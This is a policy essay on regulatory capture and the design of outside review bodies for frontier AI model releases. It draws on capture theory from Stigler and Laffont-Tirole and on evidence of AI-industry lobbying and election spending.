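# Regulatory capture and the design of review bodies for frontier AI releases

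## What a release review decides, and what can distort it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and each company generally decides for itself when to release a new model. A release review is an outside examination of a frontier model before its developer offers it to users, whether or not the examiner can block the release. A review body is an organisation that carries out such reviews or decides their result. Two governments already have something similar. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with the developers. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AI Security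 Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models but cannot block their release.

The main training run produces a model with broad abilities and little restraint. Further training turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The developer's testers then measure what it can do in the areas that worry them most, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with biological weapons, and look for ways around the refusals, known as "jailbreaks". Engineers usually add safeguards outside the model, such as a second program that scans requests and blocks some of them. Selected partners may get early access before the public release. Many developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can alter or withdraw it later. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, after which, as TechCentral pointed out, no authority can recall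 it.

An outside reviewer comes into this sequence late. By then the developer has paid for the training, probably has a launch date in mind, and holds nearly all the relevant information, including the model's design, its training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

A review body can clear a model for release as planned, clear it with conditions (for example, that the developer first strengthen a safeguard), restrict access to chosen users, or hold the model until something changes. Developers sometimes restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). A body without legal powers can only recommend one of these outcomes to the developer,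 who makes the decision.

The outcomes of a review differ in how easily they can be undone. A review body can lift a hold the next day. If a model runs on the developer's servers, withdrawing it after customers have started using it is possible but disruptive. Once a developer has been cleared to publish a model's weights and has done so, they cannot be recalled. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a mandatory review in which defenders of critical infrastructure get access first and every decision to block or release has a time limit and is as reversible as possible. That seems right for hosted models but offers much less for published weights, where a time limit on a clearance has no practical effect.

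### Two errors, and who wants them

All of these decisions rest on incomplete tests, so a review body can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or needlessly delay a safe one. With tests of a given quality, a stricter body clears fewer dangerous models but delays more safe ones. Only better testing reduces both errors at once.

An example with invented numbers shows why the pressure on a reviewer is lopsided. Suppose the evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 99 units of harm, and delaying a safe one would do 1 unit. The expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units from release and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units from a hold, so the review body should hold the model. In general, if releasing a dangerous model does harm *H* and delaying a safe one does harm *D*, a hold is better whenever the chance of danger is above *D* / (*D* + *H*), which here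 is 1 per cent.

The developer's expected losses differ from the public's. Suppose it bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on hospitals, banks and their customers. If a tenth of the harm comes back to the developer through lawsuits and lost reputation, it expects to lose about 0.5 units by releasing and 0.95 by waiting, so it presses for release, quite possibly in good faith. Its break-even point is a little over 9 per cent. For any model whose chance of danger lies between 1 and 9 per cent, release therefore benefits the developer but is a wrongful clearance from the public's point of view.

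An established company with a competing product loses nothing from a hold on another company's model and may gain customers. It benefits even when the chance of danger is so low, say one in a thousand, that the public would be better off with the release. It can ask for a hold outright, argue for a test so expensive to prepare for that only large companies can manage it, or draw attention to flaws in a newcomer's model that its own model shares. The same company may therefore want a lenient review for itself and a severe one for its rivals, so guarding only against undue leniency leaves undue severity unaddressed.

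Developers push for shorter reviews. An early draft of the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provided for up to ninety days of government access before release, and the final text provides for thirty. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports the industry's argument that the longer period would slow product releases. That is true, but thirty days may still be too short.

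The two errors also differ in who notices them. A developer knows at once when a body holds its model and will complain, but a wrongful clearance goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. After a visible disaster, officials may well feel more pressure to hold products than to clear them, since they are blamed for having let one through. An agency can then become very slow. Sexton mentions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, can take years to act, while developers release frontier models every few months.

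### Three faults behind the same bad decision

If a review body clears a model that can break into hospital networks, outsiders see only a bad clearance. At least three different failures inside the body could have led to it.

One possibility is regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly departs from the public interest in favour of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. A single lenient decision is therefore not capture, and neither is a policy that suits the industry but that the industry did not work for. In the imagined case, the developers might have spent three years persuading the body to drop its hardest cyber test. Capture can also produce needless holds, when incumbents steer the body against newcomers. The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter,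 writing in ProMarket, suggests the aims that Congress has written into statutes as one workable yardstick, but a review body that works without a statute lacks that yardstick.

Politicisation means that the interests of office-holders steer the decision. For example, a minister may want a launch to go ahead before an election, or may want to reward a friendly company. Politicisation can occur alongside capture, but it requires no effort by the industry and can hurt a developer as easily as help one. Suspicion of it arose in June 2026, when the US government placed Anthropic's Fable 5 model under export controls, which forced the company to switch it off worldwide. Sexton points out that the order followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than a systematic evaluation, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability, drew a very different response. He asks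 whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Department of War. He acknowledges that he has no proof, writing of the appearance, "if not the reality", of politicised decisions. But a body whose decisions look like favours or punishments is much less useful, because customers can no longer treat a clearance as a judgement on the evidence.

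Lack of capacity is perhaps the most common of the three. The body has too few testers, too little computing power, ten days instead of sixty, or no access to the model without its safeguards. Nobody wants the bad decision that results, but the reviewers lack the means to recognize it as bad. Carpenter and Moss complain that observers often equate capture with regulatory failure in general. This kind of failure is easy to mistake for capture, because a body that cannot run its own tests will tend to accept the developer's account.

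The distinction matters in practice because the problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Distance from the industry guards against capture, but it may cut the body off from the people who understand the models. Funding from developers would relieve a shortage of capacity but give them influence over the body. CAISSI illustrates the difficulty. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (Sexton puts the centre's budget at $15 million). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that decisions will be politicised and findings softened to suit the technology industry. Others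 think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, in which case the arrangement would increase the centre's capacity while reducing its independence.

### Two meanings of "generalist"

One popular remedy for capture is to give the decision to generalists, which can mean two things. The review body can have a broad docket, with cases from many industries, or it can have generalist staff, trained in law, economics or policy analysis rather than in the technology under review. The opposites are a narrow docket and specialist staff, who can test the technology themselves. A body may be generalist in one sense and specialist in the other.

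| | Generalist staff | Specialist staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad docket** | OIRA: draft rules from across the US government, read mostly by policy analysts and economists | A patent office: applications from every industry, read by examiners with technical training |
| **Narrow docket** | The former US Civil Aeronautics Board: airline routes and fares, handled largely by lawyers and economists | A drug regulator: medicines, reviewed by physicians, chemists and statisticians |

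OIRA, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, is the White House office that reviews draft federal rules. It is the best-known American example of a generalist reviewer, though it does not examine products. Its recruitment notice, *Policy Analyst*, describes work in "virtually every domestic policy area", and an archived OIRA page lists about 45 career staff, though that figure is old. Its place in the table needs two qualifications. First, Greenwire described an office with five subject branches, in which desk officers review rules in their areas of expertise, so a single official's docket may be fairly narrow even though the office's is broad. Second, the word "mostly" is based more on general knowledge of the office than on data. Legal Planet's *The Black Box of OIRA* (2022) criticizes the lack of hard public figures on the qualifications of OIRA's staff.

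Much of the debate about generalists confuses having a broad docket with having generalist staff. The case for a broad docket is that no one industry meets the reviewers often enough, or matters enough to them, to win them over. The case for generalist staff is that they have not come from the industry and are less likely to want a job there, though they depend on others for technical facts. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had staff who were largely generalists by training, but it dealt with a single industry. Carpenter and Moss think it probably comes closest of all American cases to meeting their standard of proof for capture, though they find the proof incomplete even there.

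A body that reviews only frontier models deals repeatedly with a handful of companies, so its docket is about as narrow as a regulator's can be, whoever staffs it. Only a body that also has other work could review frontier models as part of a broad docket.

### Why 2026, and what there is to choose

Most of this was theoretical until models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump had begun his term by rescinding his predecessor's order on AI safety evaluations, but fifteen months later his White House was preparing to vet new models, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recounts. Mythos had caused the first alarm, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its capabilities. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) set up voluntary government access to models before release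 and expressly did not authorise licensing. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the heads of the laboratories were calling for review bodies of their own design. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

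Those two proposals differ on points that anyone designing a review body has to settle, and it makes sense to start with who reviews. This covers both the range of cases the body handles and the training of its staff, because a body that cannot judge a model gains little from good rules. Next is the legal form, which determines whom the body answers to and whether it can block a release: a government agency, a self-regulatory organisation, or licensed private auditors. The third point is funding, since the legal form limits who can pay for the work. Sexton, for one, worries that private auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps. The last is procedure: what the developer must hand over and when, how long the body has, who may speak to the reviewers, and how much of the result the public can see.

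## How regulatory capture works, and what counts as proof of it

Whether any of these design choices protects a review body depends on how capture happens, which scholars have explained in different ways since the 1950s. The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought that as agencies age, they drift toward the industries they regulate. Economists later described capture as a purchase, and then as a bargain over hidden information. The last account is the most useful for a release review, which depends heavily on what the reviewer finds and whether anyone else hears of it.

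### From ageing agencies to purchased rules

Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) divides the life of an agency into four stages. During gestation, a long-standing grievance produces a reform movement and eventually a statute. In its youth the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the industry's lawyers know the business better than the agency's staff do. By maturity the public and the legislature have lost interest, only the regulated firms still deal with the agency regularly, and it begins to worry about their welfare. In old age it mostly protects the existing order, even if nobody has been bribed.

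In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Bernstein drew on the letter, and scholars have long quoted it as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the Commission did.

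In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler dropped the idea of slow decline and claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are usually the least attractive because newcomers arrive to share them. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refiner, whereas the quota went to those already in business. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

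Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why voters tolerate the oil quota. Each refiner gains a great deal from it and each household loses a little, so only the refiners organise. As ProMarket (2021) recounts the argument, a compact industry can lobby, finance campaigns and reward politicians with jobs after they leave office. Voters cannot respond in a comparable way, because they elect representatives and cannot vote on oil quotas separately.

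Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, formalised the theory in 1976 and made it less one-sided. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe it in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the regulator faces demands from consumers as well as producers and seeks the outcome that wins the most political support overall. The industry therefore gets part of what it wants. So a rule that costs AI developers money does not show that they had no influence over the review body.

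Carrigan and Coglianese also complain that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them. A legislature may want a strict regulator and still not get one, because it sees only what the regulator chooses to pass on.

### When a reviewer reports a hazard

Laffont and Tirole built their theory on that gap in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). Their model has three parties: Congress, an agency and a regulated monopoly. Congress pays the firm's costs without knowing whether the firm is efficient, but the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency keeps quiet, an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one and keep some of the money. In a release review the hidden fact is a hazard rather than a cost, so what follows adapts the model, but the logic is the same.

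1. The developer knows that its model has a hazard, say the ability to break into hospital networks. The principal, meaning the legislature or minister for whom the reviewer works, does not know.
2. The reviewer tests the model and either finds hard evidence of the hazard or finds nothing. The developer learns which.
3. A reviewer with evidence can report it or claim to have found nothing. A reviewer without evidence cannot invent any.
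4. If the reviewer reports the hazard, the principal holds the model and the developer loses an amount *G*, its stake. If the reviewer stays silent, the developer releases the model.
5. Before the report, the developer can offer the reviewer something in return for silence. A benefit worth one dollar to the reviewer costs the developer *k* dollars to provide.

The developer will spend at most *G* to avoid the hold, so the reviewer can receive a benefit worth at most *G* / *k*. Let *R* be the reward for reporting, or how much better off the reviewer is after reporting than after staying silent. The reviewer reports if

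*R* ≥ *G* / *k*.

Laffont and Tirole write *k* as one plus a "transfer cost". It exceeds one because a bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, an official would rather have cash than the same sum spent on dinners, and favouring a firm offends many officials' sense of public service. For an honest reviewer *k* is very large, so the condition holds easily. The calculation is meant to show how far a body can rely on pay when it is not sure that every reviewer is so honest.

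Laffont and Tirole think that cash bribes are uncommon and that the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers is more pervasive. Firms can also offer friendship, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help elected politicians who have influence over it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer offering jobs to making hidden payments because everyone can see it hiring former officials. Current officials then have reason to believe, without discussing it with the firm, that the firm rewards leniency.

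#### A worked case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month hold would cost a developer $200 million in lost profit, and that the developer must spend $4 to give a reviewer a future job worth $1, allowing for the salary, the wait and the risk of scandal. The developer would then spend up to $200 million to avoid the hold, which would be worth $200 million / 4 = $50 million to the reviewer, so the reward for reporting must be at least $50 million.

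No civil service pays anything like that. More fundamentally, a salary is the same whatever the reviewer reports, so raising it adds nothing to *R*. A higher salary does give the reviewer more to lose if someone later discovers the hidden evidence. But suppose that dismissal would cost the reviewer $1.5 million over a career and that the chance of discovery is one in ten. The expected loss is $150,000, less than a three-hundredth of what the condition requires. Meanwhile, a job worth $2 million to the reviewer would cost the developer $8 million, far less than the $200 million it would otherwise lose.

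In the model, the principal can pay very large bonuses for reported hazards without prompting false reports, because nobody can fabricate evidence. Real test results leave room for judgement, and a reviewer who stood to earn $50 million from a hazard would probably find one, so the body would make fewer wrongful clearances but more needless holds.

The remaining options are to reduce *G*, raise *k*, or ensure that one person's silence is not enough. The table applies these changes in order, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

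| Arrangement | Stake (*G*) | Cost of passing on $1 (*k*) | Reward needed per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, three-month hold | $200 million | $4 | $50 million |
| A ban on early job offers makes the benefit harder to pass | $200 million | $40 | $5 million |
| The hold lasts two weeks | $30 million | $40 | $750,000 |
| Five reviewers have the evidence, and all would have to stay silent | $30 million | $40 | $150,000 |

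The fear of losing a career is enough only in the last row. The example's assumptions are optimistic, since a tenfold rise in *k* is a lot to expect from a rule about jobs, and a two-week hold may be too short to fix anything. Still, it shows that several modest measures can work together when none would work alone.

Laffont and Tirole reach a similar conclusion about stakes. In their model, Congress gives firms weaker incentives to cut costs than it otherwise would, so that less money depends on the agency's report. A release review could similarly leave less to the reviewer's discretion, for example by fixing in advance which test result leads to which restriction, or by sending raw results to several offices at once. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers mistrust of regulators as a reason to limit the instruments available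 to them, and examines hearings at which outside watchdogs can challenge a proposed rule. Each of these measures has a drawback. A fixed threshold, for example, gives the wrong answer in cases that nobody foresaw when setting it and that a judicious reviewer might have got right.

Restrictions on regulators' later jobs also have drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported. For example, an official who cleared a developer's model might have to wait before joining that developer, while one who reported a hazard could join immediately.

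In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can only hide information, so only a group that gains from its silence has reason to pay for it. If an AI model is released unless someone reports a hazard, the developer gains from silence. If every AI model were instead held until the reviewer reported evidence of safety, silence would keep it off the market and a competitor would gain. Changing the default therefore changes whom the review body has to guard against, though the developer would still gain if weak evidence of safety passed for strong.

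Firms can also use threats. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. In the terms used here, a threat lowers *R*, possibly below zero, and the developer loses little if it never has to carry out the threat.

The scheme assumes a principal who wants to hear about hazards. Laffont and Tirole admit that assuming a benevolent Congress is an oversimplification. If a minister wants the launch to go ahead, the model will be released even if the reviewer reports faithfully. Rewarding the reviewer will not prevent this kind of politicisation.

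### Influence without a bargain

A developer may not need a bargain if it can control what the reviewer has time to read. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described what she called information capture. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise it, regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. (Their own study of public comments on American AI policy found little sign of this in the comments alone.)

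Suppose a developer delivers 6,000 pages of documentation to a review team of five that has ten working days to decide. If they divide the pages equally and read thirty an hour, each person spends forty hours reading, half the available time, before anyone runs a test. The important result may be on page 4,112, yet the developer has hidden nothing and could even claim to have been unusually open.

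A review team that cannot run its own tests depends on the developer, and the developer chooses which results to report. Often this dependence comes only from a lack of capacity. It becomes capture when the developer causes it for its own benefit, for instance by refusing the team access to the version of the model without safeguards.

Cultural capture changes how reviewers think, and they may be unaware of it. Carpenter and Moss, whose book includes a chapter on it by the legal scholar James Kwak, describe it as the shaping of "assumptions, lenses, and vocabularies" until the regulator thinks like the industry and can hardly imagine another approach. Shared backgrounds, friendships and the wish to be taken seriously by prominent people in the field all contribute. For example, a reviewer might come to accept that every model has jailbreaks, so a new one is no reason to delay a launch. Developers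 may sincerely believe this, and it may be true of a minor jailbreak, but a reviewer who no longer asks which jailbreaks are minor has adopted the developers' conclusion as well as their vocabulary.

Rewarding reviewers for reporting does nothing here, because they do not think there is anything to report. Mixing backgrounds within a team, or asking someone to argue for a hold, seems more promising, though neither guarantees that the team will listen.

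Carpenter and Moss apply the same definition to culture as to other forms of influence, so a shared outlook counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to create it. Under this definition, reviewers who agree with developers because they all studied in the same university departments would not be captured. The body's designers might still want to address this agreement, since the decisions could be just as bad.

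*Regulatory capture and quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can spend resources to shift a regulator's preferences, and one way of doing so also produces useful information. In the model, the industry produces less of that information if it has no hope of swaying the regulator, so making the regulator fully immune to influence is not generally the best arrangement. A review body therefore has reason to let developers argue their case, and to prefer arguments backed by data it can check.

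### Stricter rules and weaker ones

Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about regulators who protected established firms from competition. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the statute intended or than the public interest requires. They think most recent complaints concern the corrosive kind. In one of their examples, from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. In another, a bank chooses its legal form to come under the least demanding regulator.

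In a release review, requiring an expensive test that only the largest developers can prepare for might be entry-barrier capture, and quietly removing the hardest cyber test might be corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss suggest that cultural capture serves corrosive capture more easily than entry-barrier capture. All firms can agree to argue for lower costs, but arguing for barriers divides established firms from those trying to enter.

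The theory has also been used to argue against regulating AI at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that rules written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents because the largest technology companies will shape them. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and let courts adapt it. The danger to newcomers is real. But Stigler, whom Dickinson cites for the general claim, had evidence from only a few industries, and within a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which his theory had trouble explaining. Firms can also lobby for having no specific rules, so that approach does not remove the industry's influence.

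Carpenter and Moss add that capture comes in degrees. They call it weak if regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. Suppose an honest review body would prevent 100 units of harm a year at a cost of 20. If captured reviewers prevent only 50, the body still yields a net benefit of 30 and is worth repairing. If they prevent only 15, it does more harm than good. Evidence that developers have some influence is not enough to establish whether capture is weak or strong.

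### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss derive three requirements from their definition. Anyone alleging capture should first give a falsifiable account of the public interest in the case, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they must provide evidence that the industry intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

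In the earlier example, developers spent three years persuading a review body to drop its hardest cyber test. Records of forty meetings would prove that the developers had access, but not what anybody said or whether it made a difference. Lobbying letters would prove that the developers wanted the test removed and tried to get it removed, but the body may have had its own reasons for dropping it. Perhaps every model now passed the test, or the results no longer predicted anything about real attacks. The developers benefit from the removal, but they would also benefit if the body had dropped the test because it was useless.

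A stronger case would start from the body's written purpose for the test. It would show that the test was still identifying dangerous models when the body dropped it, and that the body's own technical staff had advised keeping it. It would also need evidence connecting the decision to the campaign, such as a draft that adopted the developers' reasoning after a meeting, or a similar body elsewhere that faced no campaign and kept the test. None of this is conclusive, but together it would make the innocent explanations hard to believe.

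The truck regulations of the early 1930s show that an outcome favourable to an industry can be misleading evidence of capture. Stigler compared weight limits across the 48 states and found that they were stricter where railway hauls were shorter. Trucks compete best with trains over short distances, so he attributed the pattern to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation from Carpenter. States with long railway hauls may have been less densely populated, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. Lawmakers who cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits.

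Stigler thought it legitimate to infer the true purpose of a law from its effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that this comes close to a tautology. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other possible explanations for a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes, including ordinary representation and both sides wanting the same thing for good reasons. He considers the evidentiary standards of the capture literature "rather low".

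Critics have replied that Carpenter's own standards of proof are too high. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. It notes their concession that perhaps no case meets the standard without controversy. For a release review, proof may also come too late. Capture by this definition is consistent or repeated, so proving it requires a run of decisions, and the documents that show intent tend to emerge years later, if at all. By then the developers will have released many more models. An article in ProMarket says the obstacles to preventing capture include a lack of measures for identifying it and of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

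I think the objection succeeds against anyone who would wait for proof before doing anything, but Carpenter and Moss do not ask for that.

They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, and that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to judge on inconclusive data. At a panel described in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), the moderator, Steve Croley, asked whether the remedy for capture should be preventive or come after the fact. These two kinds of remedy call for different amounts of evidence. For example, courts bar a judge who owns shares in one of the parties from hearing the case, without requiring proof that the judge would be unfair.

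The same reasoning applies to a review body. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer could buy a reviewer's silence about a hazard that would do 100 units of harm, and that a second, independent tester would halve that chance. The second tester would prevent 5 units of harm on average and be worth hiring at any cost below that, even though a one-in-ten chance is far from proof. Laffont and Tirole go further and expect most of the effects of capture to lie in the rules that exist to prevent it, with actual collusion only "the tip of the iceberg". Central review of draft regulations is one such precaution, since many of its defenders justify it by the fear that agencies will favour special interests, as Livermore and Revesz observe in *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (2013).

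How much evidence a measure needs should depend on how much harm it would do if the suspicion is wrong. Requiring reviewers to log their contacts with developers takes little effort and accuses no one, so a plausible incentive is reason enough. Dismissing a reviewer for hiding a hazard requires evidence about that reviewer. Abolishing the body on the ground that developers have captured it would also remove whatever protection it still provides, so the demanding standard seems about right for that.

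## How strong the evidence is that AI developers capture their regulators

In theory, the AI industry is well placed to capture its regulators. Dickinson mentions rapid innovation, firms that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies as conditions that favour capture. Those conditions justify suspicion, but to establish capture, Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry caused the shift. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence that AI companies try to influence policy, but much less on whether they succeed. None of the three main studies examines a release review.

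### Interviews and news reports

The first systematic account came from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of ways firms can influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most at the time.

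| Channel | What it covers | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and events with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or shaping the research that policymakers rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to prominent technologists and executives | 7 |
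| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

As an example of agenda-setting, a former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have most of the data and can produce more. In a release review, the same tactic might turn a dispute about whether a model is safe into one about how to score a single test.

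Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on when a policy had departed from the public interest.

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, and the experts may have been repeating the same news stories to one another. Wei and colleagues did not select them at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. There were hardly any regulators to capture, so the experts were describing pressure on legislators and public debate.

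In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the smaller set and 170 in the larger.

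The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They found lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Lobbying was probably more common than the Reuters figure suggests, since interviewees singled out advocacy in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. The figure is probably low because private meetings seldom make the news during a summit. A count of this kind therefore measures what journalists report and researchers save, not how common each mechanism is or whether capture is growing.

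The labels also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as disregarding existing laws and exaggerating what a technology can do, would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company may infringe copyright, for example, without having steered any regulator.

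Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count of instances is much too weak to support that. Some of the individual reports are more useful. Ten instances concerned people moving between government and industry, and in four of these a public official held a stake in a company while in office. A review body can forbid such stakes without proof that they influenced anyone.

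### What companies submit in writing

When an American agency plans a rule or asks for information about AI, anyone can send it comments. Tran and colleagues used these comments to look for information capture. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 requests from ten federal agencies and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, duplicates and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

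Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses mostly cited websites. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical literature. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to them.

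The quality of the research differed less. About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in this share between types of commenter. More than half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for over half of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

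Citations are a rough measure of evidence, because a developer can describe its own test results without citing anyone, and those results may be the most useful thing an agency receives. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments changed anything, partly because many of the requests had not led to a rule. In other fields, earlier studies that they review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 rules found that agencies had not changed the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

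AI companies do not seem to overwhelm officials through public comments. But that offers little reassurance about release reviews, where the developer submits its documents privately and universities cannot submit competing ones.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. From July to September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google still spends more than all three, regularly exceeding $3 million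 a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

Some of this spending directly concerns release reviews. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that federal rules on the release of new models are among the companies' main concerns. OpenAI disclosed contacts with Congress, the White House and several departments, including Commerce, which houses the centre that tests frontier models. The subjects included cybersecurity evaluations of those models.

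A lobbying filing does not reveal what the company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that listing a subject does not show which side a company took, and that spending does not show that any decision changed. The companies have failed at least once, when they tried to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. But although the sums are small for companies of this size, they may be enough to gain influence. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

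Election spending was much larger, and AI money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections and that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

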